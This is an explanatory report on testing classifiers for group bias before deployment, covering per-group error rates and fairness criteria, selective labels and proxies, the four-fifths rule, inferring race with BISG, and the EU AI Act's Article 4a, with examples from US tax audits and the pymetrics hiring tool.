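# Testing a classifier for bias before deployment with fairness metrics

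## What a fairness test before deployment compares

A classifier sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as job applicants to interview and applicants to reject. To test a classifier for fairness before deployment, an organisation runs it on past cases with recorded outcomes and compares the results for different groups of people, such as women and men. Most of the comparisons are simple arithmetic. Interpreting the results is harder because it depends on where the records came from and which comparisons the organisation chose.

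The comparisons are older than machine learning. American researchers devised many of them between 1966 and 1976, after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted people to ask whether school and job tests discriminated. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) identifies criteria from that decade that are identical to current ones, and reports that the work had largely died out by the end of the 1970s with no agreement on which criterion to prefer. Computer scientists returned to the question in the 2010s, and many more joined them after a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes a "recent flurry" of attempts to define fairness. In the sample of papers on AI bias assembled for *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), the yearly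 count rises from 53 in 2021 to 156 in 2025.

### From past cases to a flag

A hypothetical tax office wants a tool to choose returns for audit. Real tax offices want such tools too. According to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), over 90% of the fifty-odd countries in its tax administration forum were using AI or preparing to use it in 2023, most commonly to detect fraud and evasion.

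The office starts with returns that its auditors examined in earlier years. Each return has facts (income, deductions, type of work, number of children) and a label, the recorded outcome that the office will treat as the right answer. The label is positive if the auditor recorded an error and negative if not. A learning algorithm searches for combinations of facts that tended to go with errors and produces a formula that turns the facts on a new return into a score. If the formula is good, the office can read the score as the chance that an audit would find an error.

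Before an office can use the scores, someone must pick a threshold, the score at or above which the tool flags a return. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes the standard method, which assigns a cost to each kind of mistake. Suppose a return has probability *p* of containing an error, a needless audit costs *c*, and a missed error costs *m*. Flagging the return has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *m*. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when *p* exceeds *c* / (*c* + *m*). The threshold is one half if the two mistakes are equally bad, and a quarter if a missed error is three times as bad as a needless audit. Many offices will use a cruder method and set the threshold to produce as many audits as their staff can carry out. With either method, a person chooses whom to burden,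 and that choice is separate from how well the formula predicts.

### Where earlier decisions get into the data

A tool like this is appealing partly because no official forms an opinion of any particular taxpayer, but its makers build on the results of many opinions that officials formed earlier.

Bias can enter a fairness test most directly through the labels. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits many claims for tax credits by post, and when a taxpayer does not reply, it closes the audit as a "change", the same result it records when it finds something wrong. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, criticises the IRS for counting these cases as successes when it plans new audits. IRS officials told GAO that their own research had found Black taxpayers less likely than others to respond. A classifier trained on those records would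 treat an unanswered letter as evidence of a wrong return, and would do so more often for Black taxpayers. A fairness test using the same records would miss this error because it assumes the labels are correct.

Earlier decisions also determine which cases have labels. A tax office knows whether a return contained an error only if it audited that return, a problem researchers call selective labels. If past auditors concentrated on restaurant owners, the files will contain many of those owners' errors but little information about dentists. The IRS partly addresses this with research audits of a random sample of filers, but these made up only about 2% of its audits for tax year 2014.

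Some of the inputs the tool uses to compute its score come from old judgements. GAO found that the IRS's main system for selecting tax-credit audits contained risk scores that varied by sex and that nobody had updated since 2001.

### The four outcomes, and the tax example

When a tool processes a return that already has a label, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive is a return that the tool flagged and in which the auditor had recorded an error. A false positive is one that the tool flagged although the auditor had recorded no error. A false negative is a return with a recorded error that the tool did not flag, and a true negative is a return with no recorded error that the tool did not flag. "Positive" means only that the tool flagged the return. For a taxpayer, the harmful mistake is the false positive, because it leads to an unnecessary audit. In hiring, where a flag might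 mean an interview, the harmful mistake is the false negative, because a capable applicant doesn't get called.

The invented office tests its tool, which flags returns for audit, on 2,000 audited returns that it kept out of the training data, half from people in group A and half from group B. A return counts as "honest" if the past auditor recorded no error, though the auditor may have missed one.

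| | Error recorded, flagged (true positive) | Error recorded, missed (false negative) | Honest, flagged (false positive) | Honest, not flagged (true negative) | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 140 | 60 | 60 | 740 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 280 | 120 | 120 | 480 | 1,000 |
| Both | 420 | 180 | 180 | 1,220 | 2,000 |

A group's base rate is the share of the group with a positive label. Auditors recorded errors in 200 of 1,000 returns from group A, a base rate of 20%, and in 400 of 1,000 from group B, a base rate of 40%. The table doesn't show why the rates differ. People in group B may make more mistakes, perhaps because their tax affairs are more complicated, or auditors may have examined their returns more closely. The difference in base rates affects, among other things, whether certain fairness criteria can hold at the same time.

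The bottom row shows that the tool gets 1,640 of 2,000 returns right. The rows above show 120 mistakes in group A and 240 in group B. The basic reason for testing by group is that the overall figure hides this difference. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the same textbook, points out that developers typically check only overall accuracy, so a low average error can conceal terrible results for a minority.

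Whether the difference between 240 and 120 is unfair depends on what each count is divided by. An honest taxpayer in group B would divide the 120 needless audits by the number of honest taxpayers in the group. A manager worried about wasted staff time would divide them by the 400 audits the tool ordered there. Most of the disagreement over fairness metrics is about which number to divide by.

### Groups and individuals

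The table can't show whether any of the 120 honest people in group B whom the tool flagged would still have been flagged if they had belonged to group A, because each person appears in it only once, as a member of group B. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who made the point about school and job tests in 1961. She wrote that when groups are compared, a test can directly show only how they "differ under existing cultural conditions".

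Her question also has two readings. She may be asking what would have happened if she had filed exactly the same return and only her group had been different, which requires only a second run of the tool. Or she may be asking what would have happened if everything her group membership had affected were different too, perhaps including her job, her income and where she lives. The criterion called counterfactual fairness is based on this broader comparison, which requires a theory of what causes what in people's lives.

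A decision process can show a large gap between groups even when changing one person's race would not change that person's result. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits and estimated that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The IRS does not know anyone's race, so two people who file identical returns and differ only in race should face the same chance of selection, at least where software does the selecting. The researchers think it unlikely that differing treatment of such people explains the gap. For a Black taxpayer who was audited, being of another race and filing the same return would probably have made no difference, despite the large gap between the groups.

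In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes how a model can favour members of a group because of one feature and penalise them because of another, so that the effects cancel out. The group totals then look even, although individual members get decisions that people outside the group would not have got.

### Why deleting the group variable does not settle it

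Removing race, sex or another group variable from the data, though an obvious response, does not guarantee that a tool won't discriminate by that variable. The IRS figures should be enough to show this.

The failure is usually explained by proxy variables, which are features that stand in for the missing one because they are correlated with it. A postcode can do this for ethnicity in a segregated city. Many weak proxies can also have this effect together. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history, where one visit to one website reveals almost nothing about a person's sex but a long list of visits reveals a lot. As an idealised case, suppose a feature is normally distributed in two groups of equal size, with the same standard deviation in each, and the group averages differ by a fifth of that standard deviation. The best guess of a person's group from that feature is right about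 54% of the time. With *k* such features, independent within each group, the best guess is right with probability Φ(0.1 × √*k*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 69% for 25 features and 84% for 100. A learning algorithm with that many features can reconstruct most of the information the developers deleted, without anyone intending it, whenever doing so improves its predictions.

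Developers can't simply delete the proxies as well. *Introduction* discusses a tool that ranks applicants for a programming job. The age at which people start programming is correlated with gender, but employers also have good reason to ask about years of experience. If developers remove every feature that differs between groups, they may not have much left to predict with.

Proxies explain only part of the IRS gap. Much of the gap arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners. Elzayn and colleagues trace a large part of the gap in this group to a policy decision to prioritize wrongly claimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. When they simulated a selection tool that predicted total unreported tax instead, it picked Black claimants at a lower rate than other claimants. Changing what the tool predicted was enough to reverse the gap, even though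 race was never an input.

Deleting the group variable also means that nobody can fill in a table like the one above, because there is no record of who belongs to which group. Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate race from names and neighbourhoods, which is why they report a range as wide as 2.9 to 4.7. An organisation can instead withhold the variable from the classifier but keep it for the test.

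### What a test before launch makes possible

If a test before launch reveals a problem, the hypothetical tax office can move the threshold, change the features, redefine the label or drop the project before any honest taxpayer receives an audit letter because of the classifier. An investigation after launch can at best stop the harm from continuing.

Before launch, the office also has information that it will lose afterward. All 2,000 returns in its test have a label, including the 1,400 that the tool did not flag. If the office had used the tool from the start and auditors had opened only the returns it flagged, the office would know about the 420 errors it caught and the 180 honest returns it wrongly flagged. But it could not separate the 180 missed errors from the 1,220 honest returns among the rest. An investigator a few years later could not count the false negatives in either group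 unless the office had also audited some returns at random.

After deployment, a tool's choices can shape the records used to judge it. *Introduction* describes a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a predictive policing algorithm to police records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at about the same rate. In their simulation, the imbalance grew as new arrests fed back into the data. A test before launch avoids this particular loop, but its labels still reflect decisions that earlier officials made.

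Later investigations are also slow. Elzayn and colleagues' paper is dated July 2024 but deals mainly with returns for 2014, the latest year for which they had complete audit results. There is still room to do better with newer tools, because only 18 of the 43 IRS projects for tax compliance and fraud detection that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts were in operation in June 2025. In most of these projects, the software produces a risk score or a recommendation, and an official then decides whether to open an audit. Testing such a system on past returns measures whom the software would flag, but whom the officials would audit remains unknown until they start using it.

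## Choosing the groups and obtaining the test data

Before computing error rates, testers must specify the decision and the people subject to it, the groups to compare, and the unit within which to compare them. They then look for a sample of cases that resembles the people subject to the decision and was not used in training. These choices can determine whether the classifier passes the test.

### The decision, the people and the groups

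The invented tax office is deciding whose returns to audit, so everyone who files a return is subject to the decision. A hiring tool selects which applicants a recruiter looks at, so all applicants are subject to it, including those who would never have reached an interview. People whose records are already available, such as current employees or taxpayers audited in earlier years, are a poor substitute because the tool will mostly score other people.

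Most organisations can start with the characteristics that discrimination law protects, such as sex, ethnic origin, age, disability and religion. They should add any group that the particular decision could disadvantage for other reasons. For example, US tax rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help to support the child, so a tax office should include unmarried couples whether or not discrimination law protects them.

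Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group. In their study of US tax audits, Elzayn and colleagues counted Hispanic and multiracial people as non-Black because the name statistics they used were grouped that way. For a married couple's joint return, they used the race of the first-named filer. Other defensible choices would have given a somewhat different gap between the groups.

### The unit of comparison

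The usual American test for bias in hiring is the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines issued in 1978. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate, and a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The rule doesn't specify how to group applicants, and the ratio can depend heavily on the grouping.

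For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. An application that scored above 0.5 got a "recommend". The other applications, about 42% on average, were unlikely to reach a human recruiter.

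The researchers counted a position as showing adverse impact on a group if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was also too large to put down to luck. For the second condition they used a standard test. If the two groups have selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, and *p* is the selection rate of both together, then

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √( *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ),

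and the difference counts if *z* is at least 1.96 in size. Suppose an employer selects 15 of 30 applicants from one group and 20 of 30 from another. The ratio is 0.75, which looks bad, but *z* is only about 1.3, so chance could easily explain it.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, every group passed. When they took each position separately, many positions failed.

| | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to the White rate | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | The same, after correction |
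|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The last column corrects for the number of tests, because anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some large differences by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction ranks the positions by *p*-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the tool treated the groups alike. With *m* positions, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*m*, the next with twice that, and so on, and keeps every position up to the last one that passes. On average, no more than about 5% of the positions it keeps are false alarms. For Black applicants, it keeps about 82 of 772. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected 17.6% may matter just as much in law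 enforcement, since an agency can investigate the suspicious positions.

About 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one of those 82 positions, which received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If every position with adverse impact had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as its most selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have advanced.

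A pooled selection rate can hide disparities in individual jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. To use invented numbers, suppose it recommends 70% of Black applicants for the warehouse job and 30% for the finance job, and 50% of white applicants for each. If equal numbers apply to each job, both groups have a pooled rate of 50%, but a Black applicant for the finance job is only three-fifths as likely to be recommended as a white applicant. Grouping jobs by occupation does not help much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the Black impact ratio was 0.81, a pass, although 17% of the individual positions showed adverse impact after correction.

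Race was missing for 60% of applicants, partly because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask about it. The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given their race, so the 10.6% is a share of 772 positions, not all 1,746. They expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. They probably did, but the percentages could be too high or too low if employers that let pymetrics ask about race differ from those that did not.

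Pymetrics tried to prevent this by aiming to remove adverse impact from each model before release, and outside researchers whose study it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had such a constraint in training. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they cannot explain why the constraint fell short. The choice of people may be one reason, because a model can treat groups evenly among current employees and random game players but unevenly among those who actually apply for the job. An earlier analysis by pymetrics' own researchers found no worrying differences, but it had pooled all the positions.

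None of this establishes that any employer broke the law. The study did not measure how good the applicants were or whether the games predict performance at work, and under US law adverse impact can start an inquiry but does not settle it. The four-fifths rule is also losing official standing. On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law on job discrimination, voted to withdraw its guidelines on selection and adverse impact (SHRM, *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines*, 2026). Before the vote, the National Law Review gave January 2027 as the expected effective date and noted that other agencies could keep using the guidelines. Testers will no doubt keep using the ratio because it is easy to compute and widely understood.

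When results are counted by person instead of by application, 4% of those who applied for ten positions got no recommendation at all, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The researchers compared this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, and total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. A test of one employer's tool cannot detect such an excess, because it shows up only across employers.

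A sensible unit for testing is the set of people who face the same model and threshold for the same decision. For a tax office, that might mean testing each audit programme separately. Elzayn and colleagues found a racial gap in US audit rates, and nearly all of it (0.80 of 0.81 percentage points on their lower estimate) came from audits by post. The IRS picked Black and other taxpayers for in-person audits at roughly equal rates, so a test of that programme alone would have found little disparity. The office should choose its units before it sees any results, because someone who tries enough ways of dividing the data will eventually find one that lets the model pass.

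### Groups within groups

Pooling people can hide a gap as easily as pooling jobs. On average, a tool may treat women and men alike, and Black and white people alike, yet treat Black women very differently from the rest of the population. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which an imaginary population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and the classifier selects all the Black men and white women and nobody else.

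| Share selected | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A tester who checks only sex (the bottom row) or only race (the last column) finds no gap, but the tool rejects every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party, though it can happen unintentionally. They found milder versions when they applied standard learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a later review, follow-up experiments in 2019 showed that common techniques for making classifiers fair often even out results across single groups but leave substantial gaps between combinations of them.

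Among people who claimed the US Earned Income Tax Credit, the IRS audited Black claimants at a rate about 2 percentage points higher than other claimants, on Elzayn and colleagues' lower estimate. The difference was over 4 points among unmarried men with dependents, and smaller among married couples, unmarried women and unmarried men without dependents. An office that looked only at race would have found a gap, but would not have seen that it was largest among unmarried men with dependents.

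Checking every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical. Six yes-or-no characteristics produce 64 combinations, and a sample of 2,000 returns would put an average of 31 in each, with far fewer in some. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population, which keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating. However, a 50-point gap for 1% of people then counts the same as a 1-point gap for half of them, and people in small minorities might reasonably object to that.

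Finding the worst-treated subgroup is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that it is as hard as a learning problem for which nobody should expect a fast method that always works. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work. The tester trains a second model to predict, from group characteristics alone, whom the classifier selects. If the second model predicts better than the overall selection rate would, it has found a combination of characteristics that the classifier treats differently. Kearns and colleagues searched this way across 18 characteristics in a data set on communities and crime. An unrestricted search would always find unfairness, because every imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. A tester should therefore restrict the search to groups that can be described, and check any findings on fresh data.

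Most organisations need only name in advance the combinations of characteristics that matter for the decision, such as unmarried fathers for a tax credit or older women for a job, and collect enough cases from each group to estimate its error rates. The number of cases needed depends on how wide a confidence interval the tester can accept, which this report discusses alongside the error rates.

### A sample the tool has not seen

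A learning algorithm can fit quirks of its training data that won't recur, so its results on that data look better than its results on new cases will. The size of this gap may differ between groups. The office therefore sets some cases aside before training starts and uses them only for the test. It should divide the data by taxpayer, not by return, or the tool may be trained on someone's 2023 return and tested on their almost identical 2024 return. Holding back the most recent year is better still, since the tool will be used on future returns.

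It is harder to make the test data resemble the full population of filers. The invented office's 2,000 test returns came from people whom auditors had picked, presumably because something looked wrong, so the recorded error rates of 20% in group A and 40% in group B may be well above the rates among all filers. The proper remedy is a random sample, but this is expensive for tax returns because an auditor has to examine each one closely. The IRS conducts roughly 13,500 to 15,500 such research audits a year, and Elzayn and colleagues combined five years of them to get 71,878.

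A random sample does not have to give everyone the same chance of selection. For example, the office might audit one in 100 self-employed people at random and one in 1,000 employees, because self-employed people are the smaller group and it wants plenty of cases from them. Each self-employed person in the sample then represents 100 people and each employee represents 1,000, so the tester weights them by those numbers. The tester can use the same method to get extra cases from a small minority without distorting the totals.

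An employer with a new hiring tool could run it on current applicants for a few weeks without showing recruiters the results. This would provide data on the people the tool is meant to assess, which is enough to compare selection rates. It wouldn't provide labels, because nobody yet knows how the applicants would perform in the job. If the employer has to use old records instead, it should at least know how it got them. For high-risk systems, the data rules in the EU's AI Act cover where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were first collected (*Article 10*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

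### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations hold no record of their applicants' or clients' ethnic origin, religion or disability. They can obtain this data in three ways, each of which has flaws.

Testers can ask people which groups they belong to. People know their own background better than any database records it, so researchers check other methods against self-reports. But many people don't answer or are never asked, as happened with pymetrics, and those who do answer may not be typical. The categories also have to fit the people being asked. Pymetrics' categories followed US government practice, although London was the most common city in its data. In the US, one official reason for keeping such records is disappearing, because the EEOC voted on 8 December to end a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the make-up of their workforce, according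 to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

Testers can obtain group data by linking their records to someone else's. North Carolina's voter register includes race, which voters had to state until 1993 and can now choose to state. For Elzayn and colleagues' study, Treasury economists matched the register to tax returns by name and address, in a closed environment separate from the main analysis. They found a unique match for 47% of the records, about 2.5 million. The matching leaves out people who don't vote, have moved or share a common name, so the researchers reweighted the matched records to resemble the country and repeated their checks with six other states.

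Testers can also infer a person's group from other facts. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates the probability that a person belongs to an ethnic group from their surname and address. It starts with the group's share of the population and adjusts the odds for each clue. Suppose 12% of people are Black, so the odds that a person is Black are 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.136. If a surname is four times as common among Black people as among others, and Black people are five times as likely as others to live in a certain neighbourhood, the odds for someone with that surname and address become 0.136 × 4 × 5, or about 2.7, which is a probability of about 73%.

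Multiplying the clues assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent among people of the same race. Often they aren't, because relatives tend to live near each other, and so do people who came from the same place. BISG then counts some of the evidence twice. If the neighbourhood only doubles the odds once the surname is known, the right answer is 52%.

Elzayn and colleagues added first names, which identify Black Americans better than surnames do. They took first names from mortgage applications, surnames from the 2010 census, and the racial make-up of small areas, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, from a census survey. All three were available for 73% of tax returns. The average probability of being Black was 12.2%, the same as the Black share of the whole population in the census, and in the North Carolina data the probabilities generally tracked people's self-reported race. They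 were somewhat too low for claimants of the tax credit for low earners.

The estimates are much weaker for individuals. Only 4.4% of taxpayers had an estimated probability of being Black of 90% or more. An organisation that sorts people into "Black" and "not Black" at some cut-off will misclassify many, and those it correctly labels Black will tend to have distinctive names and live in segregated areas, so they don't represent the group. Using the probabilities as weights is better, but still leaves a bias.

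### Estimating a gap without knowing anyone's race

Suppose the invented tax office has no record of which taxpayers belong to group A and which to group B. It knows only that half its taxpayers live in streets where 90% of people belong to group B, and the other half in streets where 10% do. It audits 2.8% of taxpayers in the mostly-B streets and 1.2% in the mostly-A streets. How big is the gap between the two groups' audit rates?

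One method weights each taxpayer by the probability of belonging to each group. Group B's estimated audit rate is then 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 1.2% = 2.64%, group A's is 1.36%, and the gap is 1.28 percentage points. These estimates are correct if people on the same street have the same chance of an audit, whatever their group.

Another method assumes that the audit rate rises in a straight line with the share of group B. Going from 10% to 90% group B raises the audit rate by 1.6 points, so going from 0% to 100% should raise it by 2 points, from 1% to 3%. This is correct if only the group matters and the street has no effect. We can't tell from the audit figures whether that is true, because they would be the same if the street did matter. But if group and street both affect the audit rate in the same direction, the true gap lies between 1.28 and 2 points.

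Elzayn and colleagues proved a general version of this result and applied it to the US returns. In the matched North Carolina records, which include race, they confirmed that both effects had the same sign. Black taxpayers faced more audits than others with the same estimated probability of being Black, and within each race, people with a higher estimated probability faced more audits. By the weighting method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 points. Fitting a straight line gave a gap of 1.34 points. These two gaps correspond to the ends of the range of 2.9 to 4.7 times the audit rate of other taxpayers. Sampling error moves the lower estimate by only about a hundredth of a point, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from not knowing people's race.

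The bounds depend on both effects running in the same direction. The researchers could not confirm this for taxpayers who did not claim the credit, and in the North Carolina data the true gap for this group was slightly larger than the upper bound. The main result is better supported. It remained when the researchers used addresses alone, which avoids the independence assumption, and it appeared in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

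These figures also show a weakness of the four-fifths rule: when a burden is rare, the result can depend on which outcome the tester counts as "selection". If selection means the good outcome, as in hiring, the rule compares the 98.76% of Black taxpayers who were not audited with the 99.57% of others, and the ratio of 0.99 easily passes. If selection means being audited, the rates are 1.24% and 0.43%, and the ratio of about 0.35 fails. The comparison of audit rates is closer to what a taxpayer would want to know.

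In Elzayn and colleagues' main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the gap came from different audit rates among people who claimed the credit. They attribute much of this to the IRS's focus on wrongly claimed credits. Their main evidence is a simulation that uses the random research audits to estimate what would happen if the IRS audited the same share of claimants, 1.45%, but selected them with different aims.

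| How claimants are chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulated: largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulated: largest predicted unreported tax of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The simulated tool that looked for wrongly claimed credits came close to what the IRS does. Large overclaims usually involve a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and the researchers estimate that Black claimants made such errors more often than other claimants (27% against 16%). The largest amounts of unreported tax come from people who hide business income to appear eligible for the credit, and who are disproportionately not Black. The details of the IRS's model are confidential, but the match is strong circumstantial evidence of its aim. Audits of returns with substantial business income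 cost the IRS about $370 each, against $23 for other returns with the credit, and the researchers estimate that targeting unreported tax instead would raise the cost of auditing these claimants nearly tenfold.

The researchers could test for racial bias even though no tax return recorded race, but they needed names, addresses, a large matched sample to check their assumptions and tens of thousands of random audits. Few organisations have all of those, and for most it would be cheaper to ask people their race.

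### Article 4a of the EU's AI Act

EU data protection law also makes test data harder to obtain, because it generally forbids organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. An organisation needs a specific legal basis to use these data in a bias test. Sex and age are not special categories, so it can usually test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules.

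The AI Act of 2024 gave this permission only to providers, the organisations that develop systems, and only for systems in the Act's high-risk class. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to AI systems of every class. The lawmakers reasoned that bias can also come from how a deployer uses a system, and that tools outside the high-risk class, such as those that score permit applications, can also shut people out of public services.

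The permission is for exceptional cases. Processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and outside the core case of a high-risk provider, the bias in question must be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The organisation must then meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
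- Technical measures limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
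- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some of these conditions will affect how the test is run. Taken literally, the bar on access by other parties would stop an employer from giving a file of applicants' ethnic origins to an outside auditor or to the vendor of its hiring tool. The employer would have to run the comparison in-house and share only the totals. Because of the deletion rule, an organisation that wants to repeat the test a year after launch may have to collect the data again. Article 4a permits an organisation to use sensitive data but doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, so data will still be missing for people who don't answer.

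The extension was controversial. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities wanted any such processing to stay strictly necessary and clearly limited (as described by the National Law Review), and the final text largely requires this. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) objected that the proposal made it easier to process sensitive data about people who already face discrimination, when it should have placed stronger duties on those who build and use AI. Article 4a does not resolve that objection, because its second paragraph, which covers deployers and every system outside the high-risk class, expressly creates no obligation to look for bias. High-risk providers do have such a duty under another part of the Act, but the same reform postponed many of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

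## Computing error rates for each group

Once each return has a label and a group, the tax office can calculate how often its tool makes each kind of mistake in each group. These rates come from a limited sample and apply only to the threshold the office used.

### Five rates from one table

The office needs four counts for each group: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN).

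| Rate | Formula | For the tax tool | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | Honest returns that it flags | 60/800 = 7.5% | 120/600 = 20% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | Returns with errors that it misses | 60/200 = 30% | 120/400 = 30% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | Returns with errors that it flags | 140/200 = 70% | 280/400 = 70% |
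| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | Flagged returns that contain errors | 140/200 = 70% | 280/400 = 70% |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / all returns | All returns that it flags | 200/1,000 = 20% | 400/1,000 = 40% |

Many definitions use the TPR, which is 1 minus the FNR. It equals the PPV here only because the number of returns the tool flags in each group happens to match the number with recorded errors. A tool that flagged every return would have a TPR of 100% and a PPV equal to the base rate.

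The tool misses 30% of the errors in each group, and 70% of the audits it triggers in each group would find an error. Yet a taxpayer with no errors is 2.7 times as likely to be audited in group B as in group A. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool with equal PPVs and equal FNRs must have unequal FPRs.

### Which criteria the tool passes

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be the same in every group. To state the criteria exactly, let *G* be the taxpayer's group, *Y* the return's label (1 if positive, 0 if negative) and *Ŷ* the tool's output (1 if it flags the return, 0 if not). Group A's FPR is then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = A), the probability that the tool flags a return given that its label is negative and the taxpayer is in group A.

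- Demographic parity requires P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B). The flag rates are 20% and 40%, so the tool fails.
- Equalised odds requires P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), both for *y* = 0 and for *y* = 1. The TPRs match but the FPRs don't, so the tool fails.
- Equal opportunity makes the same demand for *y* = 1 only. Both TPRs are 70%, so the tool passes.
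- Predictive parity requires P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = A) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = B). Both PPVs are 70%, so the tool passes.

Calibration within groups applies to the score *S* used to set the flag. It requires P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *g*) = *s* for every score and every group. For example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group must have positive labels. The table contains only flags, so it can't show whether the tax tool meets this condition.

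Of these criteria, only demographic parity can be checked without labels. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the free software package Fairlearn, warns that the labels may be of little use for testing the other criteria if the data contain historical biases.

### When a flag is a benefit

Suppose the same counts described 2,000 job applicants, with a flag meaning an interview and a positive label meaning a capable applicant. The tool would turn away 30% of capable applicants in each group. Group B's higher FPR, which was a burden on its honest taxpayers, would now favour its weaker applicants, because 20% of them would get an interview, compared with 7.5% of group A's.

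Equal opportunity suits cases like hiring. Fairlearn recommends it where an extra false positive is much less likely to cause harm than a missed true positive. In a tax audit, the criterion only ensures that the tool catches wrong returns equally often in each group, and does not limit how often the tool flags honest taxpayers.

A tester can also reverse the coding, so that "positive" means an honest return and a positive output means leaving it alone. Equal opportunity then compares the shares of honest returns that the tool leaves alone, and the tool now fails because those shares are 92.5% and 80%. A vendor could truthfully announce either result, so a buyer should ask for each group's rate, described in plain words such as "the share of honest taxpayers whom the tool flags".

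### Reducing several rates to one number

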